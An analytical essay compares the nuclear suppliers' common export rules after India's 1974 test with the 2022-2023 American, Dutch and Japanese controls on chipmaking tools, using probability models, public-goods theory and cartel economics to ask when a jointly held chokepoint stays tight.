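# Nuclear supplier restraint after 1974 and the alignment of American, Dutch and Japanese chip-tool controls

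## The two sets of export controls and the technologies they cover

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or know-how abroad, or allow it only under licence. A government acting alone often achieves little, because the buyer can go to a supplier in another country. Supplier states have therefore tried at various times to refuse sales together.

After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, seven supplier states negotiated common conditions for nuclear exports in secret talks in London. The group grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States that brought their controls on chipmaking machines closer to American rules aimed at China. Both cases concern a chokepoint, meaning an input that a buyer needs, few suppliers can provide and is hard to replace.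 In both, several states control the chokepoint, and each has companies that lose money when the state blocks a sale. A chokepoint is tight when the buyer gets little of the input, or gets it late and at high cost. Whether it stays tight depends on politics and on what the suppliers are withholding.

### How a civil nuclear programme can yield a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Two industrial processes can produce bomb material from natural uranium, and the civil nuclear industry uses both.

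Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while a bomb takes about 90 percent. The same machines can produce both, and enriching uranium to reactor level takes more than half the work needed to reach 90 percent.

Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the fuel among intensely radioactive waste. It can't be used in a weapon until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Some countries do this to make new reactor fuel. Fuel that stays in the reactor for years, as a power company would want, builds up plutonium isotopes that make a bomb harder to design, while fuel removed early yields weapons-grade plutonium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers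 Group* describes technologies of this kind as especially sensitive because they can lead directly to weapons-usable material.

India took the plutonium route, using equipment that Canada and the United States had provided for research. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply a reactor like its own at Chalk River, and the United States provided the heavy water, according to a history by the Nuclear Museum. Heavy water slows neutrons but absorbs very few of them, so the reactor could run on natural uranium and India did not need enrichment. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in July 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay, where India also had a reprocessing plant.

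CIRUS produced 40 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 300 days at full power would yield about 12 kilograms, compared with about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. According to a declassified telegram described in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, Canadian inspectors who visited in 1968 put India's maximum annual production at the same 12 kilograms. They also noticed that some fuel had spent so little time in the reactor that its plutonium would be weapons-grade.

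The suppliers had little control over any of this. India had promised to use the heavy water for research into atomic energy and its use for peaceful purposes. The State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable sent on the day of the test, dates that promise to 1956. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) show that both suppliers saw the loophole in it. In October 1970 the State Department told India that nobody could distinguish a "peaceful nuclear explosion" from a weapons test, and that a test would be incompatible with the two countries' nuclear agreements. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In February 1972 State Department analysts predicted that India would probably call its device peaceful and therefore consistent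 with its promises.

India used this loophole on 18 May 1974, when it exploded a plutonium device in the Rajasthan desert near Pokhran and announced a peaceful nuclear explosion. *The Peaceful Explosion*, a short account of the project, dates Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's authorisation to 7 September 1972 and puts the team at about 75 scientists and engineers. The test surprised Washington, which had given intelligence on the Indian programme low priority. Better intelligence would not have closed the loophole, because the suppliers had not agreed on a penalty. According to the National Security Archive, Canada stopped its deliveries of reactor fuel and equipment after the test and the Soviet Union supplied them instead, an example of backfilling, in which one supplier sells what another has stopped selling.

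### What the treaty and the Zangger Committee already required

Rules on nuclear exports already existed in 1974. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and which India never signed, divides countries into five nuclear-weapon states and all others. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on their nuclear material, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

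The important clause for suppliers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is Article III, paragraph 2. It bars parties from providing nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material fit for a chain reaction, unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The drafters did not define the quoted phrase, so a supplier who read it narrowly could win orders away from one who read it broadly.

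Fifteen states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 to settle on a common reading, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The Zangger Committee's *History* gives "fair commercial competition" as part of the purpose. By 1972 they had agreed on a list of items, soon known as the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. It covered reactors as well as reprocessing and enrichment plants. A buyer outside the treaty had to meet three conditions, which a working paper by the Zangger Committee (2026) sets out:

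- no use of the material in nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive;
- IAEA safeguards on the supplied items and on nuclear material made or used with them;
- no re-export to another country outside the treaty unless that country accepts safeguards too.

The words "other nuclear explosive" ruled out India's argument about peaceful explosions. They came too late for CIRUS, and the members had the IAEA publish their understandings only on 3 September 1974, more than three months after the test. The understandings were not legally binding; each member undertook to apply them through its own export rules. They also left a large gap because safeguards were tied to the imported item. A buyer outside the treaty could import an inspected reactor and run an uninspected home-built plant beside it. Full-scope safeguards, which require inspection of all nuclear material in the buyer's country,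 would close that gap, but the suppliers did not agree to demand them until 1992.

France belonged to neither the NPT nor the Zangger Committee. It had tested a bomb in 1960 and would have joined the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, but it saw the treaty as a way for the two superpowers to lock in their advantage. It said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party, but it did not accede until 1992. The Zangger Committee existed to interpret the treaty, so France stayed out of that too. France was a serious exporter of reactors and reprocessing technology, and if the other suppliers had agreed on a common policy without it, it could have sold to the customers they refused. The suppliers therefore needed a new forum. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* describes the London meetings as a gathering of major suppliers "in and outside of the NPT".

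### How chipmaking tools work and who makes them

A chip factory builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. The *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for lithography machines, describes the cycle. The factory deposits a thin film of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive layer called the resist. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. The factory bakes and develops the resist, etches away the unwanted material with reactive gases, and strips off the remaining resist before starting the next layer. The whole process can take six months and hundreds of steps. During production, inspection and measuring tools check that each layer lines up with the one below and look for defects.

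None of these machines can stand in for another: a factory with superb lithography and no etching tools makes no chips. Lithography gets the most attention because it sets the size of the smallest features, through a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature that the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the lens or mirrors gather, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can lower by tuning the process. For a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25, so printing still finer features requires a shorter wavelength or a higher NA.

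The machines differ in wavelength and NA. The best dry deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light with air between the lens and the wafer, which limits NA to about 0.93. Immersion DUV machines use the same light but replace the air with a film of water, which raises NA to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and, in the standard model, mirrors with an NA of 0.33. With k₁ set to 0.3 for all three, the formula gives about 62 nanometres for dry DUV, 43 for immersion and 12 for EUV.

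A chipmaker can print finer details with an immersion machine than the formula allows for one exposure by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a technique called multiple patterning. This requires more masks and more steps, and usually produces more faulty chips. An embargo on EUV alone therefore raises the buyer's cost of making advanced chips but does not prevent the buyer from making them, which is why so much of the later argument between governments was about immersion DUV.

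| Tool | American makers | Dutch makers | Japanese makers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV lithography | none | ASML | none |
| Immersion DUV lithography | none | ASML | Nikon |
| Dry DUV lithography | none | ASML | Nikon, Canon |
| Resist coating and developing | none of weight | none | Tokyo Electron, Screen |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | ASM International | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric |
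| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | none | Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | ASML | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec |

Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS soon after the January 2023 understanding. American companies lead in deposition, etching and process control, and are the only suppliers in some categories. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, McGuire (2025) made the stronger claim that nobody can manufacture advanced chips without tools from the United States and its allies. The division by country is not exact, because ASML's machines contain light sources from its American subsidiary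 Cymer and optics from Zeiss in Germany.

### Licences, lists and the reach of American law

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. Officials may review applications case by case, weighing each on its merits, or start from a presumption of denial, which in practice is close to a ban. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles most such licences.

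A control by item applies to a type of good, whoever buys it, while a control by customer applies to a named buyer. The United States lists the goods on the Commerce Control List and the buyers on the Entity List. Each kind of control has a typical loophole, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) has examples of both. The Chinese company Huawei, which was on the Entity List, sold its Honor business in 2020. Honor was not on the list, so it could resume dealing with American suppliers. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Nvidia's AI chips in 2022, Nvidia slowed the data link in a version for China from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold that instead.

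Other controls depend on end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the good. CSIS illustrates this with SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips. Under the American rules of 2022, an etching tool that works for both old and new chips could go to an SMIC plant making 28-nanometre chips, but exporting it to a plant making 14-nanometre chips faced a presumption of denial. The exporter therefore has to know which chips each plant makes. (The nanometre figures name generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

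American export controls apply to goods leaving the United States and, under two rules, to some foreign-made goods that never enter the country. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, which is 25 percent for most goods bound for China. A foreign machine worth $100 million would be covered if it contained $30 million of such parts, but not if it contained $20 million. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The Commerce Department used it in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei, and extended it to chipmaking tools in 2024.

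To an ally, such a claim means that Washington decides what its companies may sell, and the dispute continues. In November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch government had objected on these grounds to the MATCH Act, a proposed American law that would cover ASML's sales to China.

### The American rule of 7 October 2022

The United States first used most of these instruments together against China's chip industry in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted both advanced chips and the means of making them. On the chip side, it added high-performance AI chips to the Commerce Control List. It also created new foreign direct product rules for such chips and for supercomputers, and tightened a similar rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on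 the Entity List.

The measures on manufacturing are the ones that bear on the Netherlands and Japan. They apply to factories in China that make chips beyond certain thresholds, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives as follows:

- logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, with transistors that are no longer flat;
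- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

An exporter needed a licence to send such a factory anything covered by American export rules, including ordinary tools and spare parts. A new entry on the control list covered 11 types of advanced tool, by CSIS's count, and these needed a licence for any factory in China. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants were subject to a presumption of denial, while those for plants owned by companies from friendly countries were reviewed case by case. "U.S. persons", who include American citizens wherever they work, needed a licence to help the restricted factories, even with goods that contained nothing American. This rule affected Americans employed by foreign toolmakers. The tool controls took effect on the day of the announcement, the limits on U.S. persons on 12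 October and most of the rest on 21 October.

The rule did not stop a Dutch or Japanese company from selling its own machines with its own staff, as long as the machines avoided American content and fell outside the product rules. The bureau described the new list controls as unilateral and said it would replace them if an international export control regime adopted its own. CSIS judged that China alone would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. That is a rough estimate from analysts who approved of the policy, and it depends on foreign firms developing new products very quickly. But the United States was worried enough about such help to send negotiators to The Hague and Tokyo.

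The United States has since relaxed some of its chip controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. From 15 January 2026, some AI chips moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Both changes apply to finished chips, not to the machines that make them.

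Both supplier agreements have little legal force. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcement, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments announced no terms when they reached their 2023 understanding.

| | Nuclear exports | Chipmaking tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled items | Nuclear material, reactors, reprocessing and enrichment plants; from 1992 also goods with both nuclear and other uses | Advanced lithography, deposition, etching and inspection tools |
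| Suppliers | Seven states at first, 48 now | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| Targets | All non-nuclear-weapon states, above all those with uninspected facilities | China, which the American rules name and the Dutch and Japanese rules do not |
| Legal form | Voluntary guidelines, adopted by consensus and applied through national law | Separate national regulations after an informal understanding |
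| Main dates | London talks from 1975; guidelines agreed 1977, published 1978; full-scope safeguards 1992 | American rule October 2022; understanding January 2023; Japanese rules July 2023; Dutch rules September 2023 |

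## What makes a chokepoint held by several states tight

A chokepoint is tight to the extent that the buyer gets less, waits longer or pays more than it would have without the controls. A country that would have bought 100 machines at $50 million each might get only 20, pay $80 million for each and open its factory three years late. No single number combines these three effects, and their importance varies with the item. A chip industry needs hundreds of machines and then years of spare parts, so a control that lets a fifth of them through still hurts. A country that wants plutonium for a few bombs needs only one reprocessing plant, so halving the number on offer would not stop it. The suppliers can hope only to refuse every plant or to gain time.

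Tightness is different from compliance and from political success. Suppliers can keep every promise they made while the buyer still gets all it wants, if the promises were narrow. And a buyer that is short of machines may still refuse to change its policy. Most research on joint restraint measures compliance or political success, so its findings need some reinterpretation to apply to tightness.

Market share is a poor guide to tightness unless the suppliers hold nearly all of the market. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a dominant power loses leverage quickly as its share falls from 95 percent to 85, and that an alternative provider with even 10 percent of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. Part of this is arithmetic. A buyer with a tenth of world demand could get half of what it needs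 from an outside supplier with 5 percent of world capacity, and all of it from one with 10 percent. A buyer with 40 percent of world demand could get only a quarter of what it needs from the supplier with 10 percent. Their main example is financial services, and a payment network can probably take on new customers faster than a lithography company can, so the exact percentages may not apply to machines. But leverage still depends on the buyer lacking alternatives. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) make this point about ASML in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, where they write that the threat to withhold its lithography machines has force only as long as China cannot buy or make close substitutes.

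### Substitute and complementary suppliers

Substitute suppliers are suppliers any one of which can meet the buyer's need alone, so all of them must refuse. Complementary suppliers each provide something that the buyer cannot do without, so one refusal is enough. If each of n suppliers refuses with probability r in a given year, and each decides independently of the others, then:

- probability that all n substitutes refuse = rⁿ
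- probability that at least one of n complementary suppliers refuses = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose each supplier independently refuses to sell in a given year with probability r = 0.95, an invented figure that makes each one look reliable. If the suppliers are substitutes, all of them must refuse to keep the buyer out. The probability that they all refuse in one year is 0.857 with three suppliers and 0.698 with seven. Over ten years it falls to 0.21 and 0.03, so seven suppliers will almost certainly let at least one sale through. If the buyer instead needs inputs from all three suppliers, the probability that at least one refuses in a given year is 0.9999.

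The 0.999 figure for complementary suppliers is a little too high, because a buyer can stockpile. It could buy the first input in one year and the second four years later, so each supplier would need to sell only once. The chance that a given supplier sells at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40, and the chance that all three do is 0.06. The block therefore holds for the decade with probability 0.94, which is still far higher than the 0.21 for three substitutes.

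Real items mix the two patterns.

| Item | Who could supply it | Relation between suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s | French or West German companies | Substitutes |
| Immersion DUV machine | ASML or Nikon | Substitutes, though ASML sells far more of them |
| EUV machine | ASML, using American components | Complementary: the Netherlands controls the machine, the United States the components |
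| Most etching and deposition tools | American or Japanese companies | Substitutes within each type of tool |
| The 11 advanced tool types on the American list of 2022 | American companies only, in the judgement of CSIS | A single supplier state |

A chip factory needs lithography, etching and deposition tools, so it cannot run without all three categories, even where suppliers within a category can replace one another. Suppose each category has two such suppliers, and each supplier refuses to sell with probability 0.95. Then both suppliers in a given category refuse with probability 0.90, and the factory lacks at least one category with probability 0.999. Bomb material is different because a country needs only one of two routes, enriching uranium or separating plutonium. If suppliers block each route with probability 0.95, they block both with probability 0.90.

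### Why the suppliers' decisions affect one another

Suppliers do not decide independently, and the errors this introduces run in both directions.

A supplier can earn more from a sale when the other suppliers refuse to sell. The October 2022 American controls could have had this effect on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. According to CSIS, these companies had increasingly stayed out of the product lines that American companies dominated, because entering would have cost billions or tens of billions of dollars in research for a small share of the market. Without American competitors in China, the same research might have paid for itself. One supplier's refusal can therefore lead others to develop substitutes that did not exist before. If two suppliers each refuse with probability 0.95 and the third, seeing a market to itself, refuses with probability 0.8, the probability that all three refuse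 is 0.72, compared with 0.857 if the third were as likely to refuse as the others.

Other exporters undermined the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union that followed the invasion of Afghanistan. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) recounts that eight days after the announcement, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community pledged to limit their sales. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina left the embargo and signed a five-year supply agreement in April 1980. Australia and then Canada also increased their sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office. None of these governments had approved of the invasion, but each had less reason to hold back once another was selling.

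Pressure from a common leader has the opposite effect. Suppose all the suppliers refuse to sell when one powerful state presses them, and all sell when it does not. If it presses them in 95 years out of 100, the probability of a joint refusal in any year is 0.95, whether there are three suppliers or seven. Over ten years it is 0.60, compared with 0.03 for seven independent suppliers. But a common leader weakens complementary suppliers, whose strength comes from the small chance that they all give way together. If they all follow one leader, a change of mind by that one government is enough to make them all give way, and the figure of 0.9999 falls to 0.95.

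The buyer can also make offers. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia 2026) models a sanctioning state and its target bidding for the support of a third country, and applies the model to Russian oil, with India and China together as the bystander. In the version that best matches the data, India and China cooperate with Russia, and Russian welfare falls by 0.87 percent. Sanctions could have reduced it by up to 1.45 percent if India and China had acted alone, and by 2.15 percent if they had joined the sanctions. These estimates are of little use for judging export controls, because the bystanders are buyers rather than suppliers and the policies are tariffs. But the model also finds that the sanctioner sometimes does best by bidding and losing, because the target then has to offer the bystander more, and this probably applies to export controls too. A reluctant supplier that eventually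 sells at a much higher price still imposes a cost on the buyer.

### The least willing supplier

Economists treat joint restraint as a public good because every supplier benefits when the buyer goes without, including those that gave up nothing. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) distinguishes such goods by how individual contributions combine. The group gets the smallest contribution anyone makes under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule. Restraint follows the weakest-link rule when suppliers are substitutes, since the buyer goes to whichever is least strict. It follows the best-shot rule when suppliers are complements, since the buyer needs all of them and the strictest is enough to stop it.

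Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* defines the weakest-link rule as X = min(xᵢ), where X is the outcome and xᵢ is member i's contribution. In its two-member case, each member has a maximum that it would never exceed, however much the other gave, and the outcome is the lower of the two maxima. Suppose one supplier is willing to refuse ten kinds of equipment and another only six of those. Once the second sells the other four, the first gains nothing by refusing them, so both refuse only six. Common rules among substitute suppliers should therefore settle near what the least willing member accepts, unless someone pays or presses that member to go further.

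The theory of public goods gives more reason to expect restraint from substitute suppliers than the probabilities suggested. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than they do for ordinary public goods, and further short under the best-shot rule. A substitute supplier knows that its own refusal is indispensable, but a complementary supplier can leave the refusing to someone else and keep its sales. If all the complementary suppliers reason like this, nobody refuses. It is therefore unsafe to assume that each one is very likely to refuse.

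Two of the model's assumptions fit export controls badly. It assumes that the smallest contribution alone decides the outcome, but if Nikon sold immersion machines and ASML did not, a Chinese factory would still get fewer machines than if both sold. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find that such "weaker-link" goods, in which contributions above the smallest also count, are common in cooperation between states. The model also assumes that contributing costs a supplier the same whatever the others do, but a supplier that holds back while its rivals do the same gives up an unusually profitable sale. Including that temptation requires a model in which the suppliers interact repeatedly.

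### When restraint pays

Let S be the yearly value of restraint to a supplier while everyone holds back. This is mostly security, minus the lost sales. Let P be what the supplier gains in the year it sells alone, and let c be the yearly value of open competition, with every supplier selling. The interesting case is P > S > c, where the supplier would most like to be the only seller but prefers general restraint to open competition.

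Now assume that the other suppliers notice a sale within the year and respond by selling too, permanently. The supplier values a gain next year at a fraction δ of the same gain today. This fraction is its discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient supplier. The two options are worth:

- holding back for ever: S + δS + δ²S + … = S / (1 − δ)
- selling now: P + δc / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when

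δ ≥ (P − S) / (P − c)

With P = 10, S = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 6/9, or 0.67. A penalty of 4 on the seller reduces the value of the first sale from 10 to 6 and lowers the threshold to 2/5, or 0.4. With a penalty of 6, the sale is worth 4, no more than a year of restraint, so even a supplier with no interest in the future would hold back from selling.

On these figures, a supplier that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would probably hold back, since its δ of about 0.91 is well above 0.67. But this depends heavily on how quickly the other suppliers notice a sale and how long the chokepoint is expected to last. If they take three years to notice, the seller collects P three times and the threshold rises to 0.87; with five years it is 0.92. The future also counts for less if the supplier expects the chokepoint to disappear. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that the buyer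 will learn to make the input itself, after which nobody's restraint is worth anything, a supplier with a δ of 0.95 has an effective δ of 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, slightly below the original threshold.

The assumption most likely to fail is S > c. A supplier that does not feel threatened by the buyer may put little value on restraint. If S is only 0.5, the threshold is above 1 and patience does not help, because the supplier prefers open competition. Keeping such a supplier restrained when δ is 0.95 requires a penalty of 19, nearly twice the value of the sale. Much of the diplomacy in both cases concerned suppliers that did not share Washington's estimate of S.

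The punishment in the model also suits supplier states poorly. When a company undercuts a price agreement, its rivals can cut their prices in return. When a state sells a reprocessing plant, the other suppliers would gain nothing and damage their own security by selling the same buyer a second one. Drezner similarly argues that a sanctions coalition has good reason to threaten defectors in advance, but less reason to carry out the threat afterwards. Penalties therefore have to come from elsewhere in the states' relationship, such as access to a market or to components, which the United States was able to use.

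### Detecting a hidden sale

The delay before the other suppliers notice a sale is the central problem in the economics of cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, started from the observation that a member who can secretly break such an agreement earns more than one who keeps it. Somebody therefore has to enforce the agreement, which for Stigler basically meant detecting violations. If rivals have a probability p of hearing about any one secret price cut, they hear about at least one of n cuts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, this is 0.634 for cuts to 100 customers and 0.99996 for cuts to 1,000.

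By this reasoning, a toolmaker that secretly supplied hundreds of machines would soon be caught, but the sale of a few valves or a set of drawings might never be discovered. Whether the sale of a single large plant is discovered depends on how conspicuous that sale is.

Stigler thought that rivals would mostly infer cheating from shifts in business, since cheats deny it. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a die that may be loaded to illustrate the difficulty of telling cheating from bad luck. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers serve 100 customers, and 90 percent of customers normally stay with their supplier. A seller could increase its sales by about 50 percent, taking a little from each of its nine rivals, before any of them had good grounds for suspicion. If the nine pooled their information, the limit would fall to about 29 percent. For the same reason,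 exchanging records between licensing offices should make cheating easier to detect, even if nobody has the power to punish it. Stigler cautioned, however, that one of the members of the pool may be the cheat.

Stigler also expected agreements to hold better against small buyers than large ones, since a secret concession to a small buyer is not worth the risk. This is a problem for export controls, whose targets are often states with large budgets that are willing to buy in secret. Stigler acknowledged that the evidence for the theory was limited. Across 17 American industries, profits were related to concentration only in highly concentrated industries, roughly those at least as concentrated as a market split equally among four companies. This fits the idea that going from three suppliers to seven substantially weakens a chokepoint, but the sample was small and the companies sold ordinary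 goods.

The analogy between export-control groups and cartels has limits. Members of an export-control group lose money by restricting sales, while a cartel profits from doing so. A cartel can also survive moderate cheating because most buyers still pay the high price, but a single sale of a reprocessing plant may defeat the whole purpose of the suppliers' restraint.

### Why good compliance can mean little

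If suppliers expect trouble with enforcement, they can avoid it by promising less. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, used this point against scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had found that states generally keep their agreements without much threat of punishment. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended clearer rules, technical help and openness. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which agreements to make, and tend to choose ones they would have little reason to break. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75 percent and still makes about as few mistakes as a fully funded rival, because it has switched to easier pieces.

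They measure an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100 percent agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other withdraws its own reduction for a time. A 5 percent reduction is stable if this punishment lasts two periods. Larger reductions make cheating more tempting and so need longer punishments. Even if the punishment never ends, the largest stable reduction is about 37 percent. The logic is the same as in the supplier's choice above, except that the parties now choose the depth of the agreement.

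Downs and colleagues found many shallow agreements. The second American–Soviet treaty on strategic arms, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the reductions in ozone-depleting chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. World trade rules, in contrast, became more demanding and acquired stronger enforcement at about the same time. Downs and colleagues conceded that some deep agreements work with little enforcement, and gave the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War as possible examples, although the Soviet political system was collapsing by then. Depth is hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without the agreement, and estimating that is always partly guesswork. Still, a low count of violations is weak evidence that a chokepoint is tight without an estimate of which sales the suppliers would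 have made if there were no rules.

Managerial explanations still partly apply to export controls. The Zangger Committee's list made the export clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty less ambiguous without punishing anyone. Clear lists help suppliers that want to hold back but worry that others are reading the rules more loosely, though they have less effect on a supplier that wants the sale.

### Do coalitions weaken sanctions?

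Drezner found that in economic sanctions episodes from 1914 to 1990, more international cooperation was associated with smaller concessions by the target, unless an international organisation supported the sanctions, in which case it was associated with larger ones. Drezner's explanation is that informal coalitions tend to break up, and a target that expects this will wait. The temptation to leave also grows with the size of the coalition, because a defector can gain more trade, monitoring is harder, and each member matters less. Organisations help mainly by reassuring members that the others are holding firm and by giving governments an argument against exporters at home, and to a lesser extent by punishing defectors afterwards.

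This result is worrying for the 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which has no organisation behind it, but the evidence is mixed. An organisation backed the sanctions in only 24 of the episodes. Using newer data, Bapat and Morgan found in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* that sanctions by several states work more often than those by one, though they agreed that it matters whether an institution is involved.

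Both studies also measure whether the target gave in, not whether it went without the product. Drezner's figures on the economic cost to the target are closer to a measure of tightness. That cost rose with the level of cooperation, and organisational support added only a little. In the episodes with the most cooperation, the sanctioning states accounted for 56 percent of the target's trade, compared with 18 percent where one state acted alone. A coalition can thus be bad at extracting concessions and still make a product scarce, at least while it lasts, and scarcity is often all that export controls aim for.

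### Four kinds of leak

A controlled item can reach the buyer in ways that differ in who broke which rule. Suppose states A, B and C have agreed not to supply certain equipment to state D.

A defection is a sale that breaks a commitment the supplier has accepted. For example, state A defects if it promised not to sell enrichment plants to state D, but its government then licenses the sale of one because a shipyard town needs the work.

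An exception is a sale that the group expressly allows, either in its rules or by a separate decision. For example, the rules bar fuel for D's reactors, but all three states vote to let B deliver one load for a reactor that D has opened to inspectors. No one has cheated, but D can now save its own uranium for other purposes.

A lawful gap is a sale that defeats the purpose of the controls but breaks no rule of the seller's country. For example, B requires a licence for machines that print features smaller than 40 nanometres. A company in B sells D a machine rated at 42 nanometres, and D prints the smaller features by exposing each layer twice.

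In evasion, smugglers and other private parties break their own country's law. For example, a trader in C declares vacuum pumps as dairy equipment, ships them to a fourth country and has a partner forward them to D. The government of C never approved the sale and may not know about it.

The boundaries depend on what each state has promised. Backfilling by B is a defection if B promised not to replace A's sales, and a lawful gap otherwise. Smuggling comes close to defection when a government knows about it and ignores it. Drezner's account of sanctions distinguishes only between private "sanctions busting" and "backsliding" by governments, with no separate category for sales that were always legal.

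Each leak needs a different remedy. Customs inspections can catch the trader in C, but they would not stop the machine from B, which B's law allows. A penalty may deter A from licensing the plant. An exception needs the group's consent, so any member can block it if the group decides by consensus. Only B can close the gap in its own law, and it may have set the limit at 40 nanometres because its company sells machines rated at 42.

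## How the nuclear suppliers agreed on common rules, 1974 to 1992

On 25 March 1974, almost eight weeks before India's nuclear explosion near Pokhran, a committee of American under secretaries proposed talks among nuclear suppliers on limiting reprocessing and enrichment exports. The Zangger Committee's list covered the plants but not the know-how for building them, and the under secretaries doubted that its members would keep to the list if France undercut them. The historian William Burr collected their report and many later records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The report shows that the idea was slightly older than Stewart (2025) suggests in *Finally a functional regime*, which draws mainly on British files and traces it to discussions between Kissinger and his staff at the end of July 1974.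 Kissinger, then secretary of state, became willing to push the idea that summer.

An earlier attempt at common rules had failed. In the 1960s, when India was looking for a power reactor, the United States brought together a Western Suppliers Group. Drawing on Isabelle Anstey's study of the trigger lists, Stewart finds that the group's members came to agree on the problem but set up no common controls. France in particular insisted on deciding case by case.

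### Why Kissinger wanted a small, secret meeting

Henry Kissinger was an unlikely sponsor, because he and President Nixon had thought little of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1974 two officials, Jerome Kahan and Charles Van Doren, made the case to him largely in terms of American power. They wrote that more nuclear-armed states would raise the danger of nuclear war and weaken American influence by making other countries feel more independent. If new nuclear states or even "subnational groups" could threaten the United States, it would have to restructure its defences, which would be costly.

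At a staff meeting on 2 August, Kissinger agreed to go ahead. He expected the United States to end up leading, but he did not want it to do the work alone. He argued that no new nuclear country would threaten the United States before it threatened fifty others, and he was reluctant to have Americans "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that ought to worry those others more.

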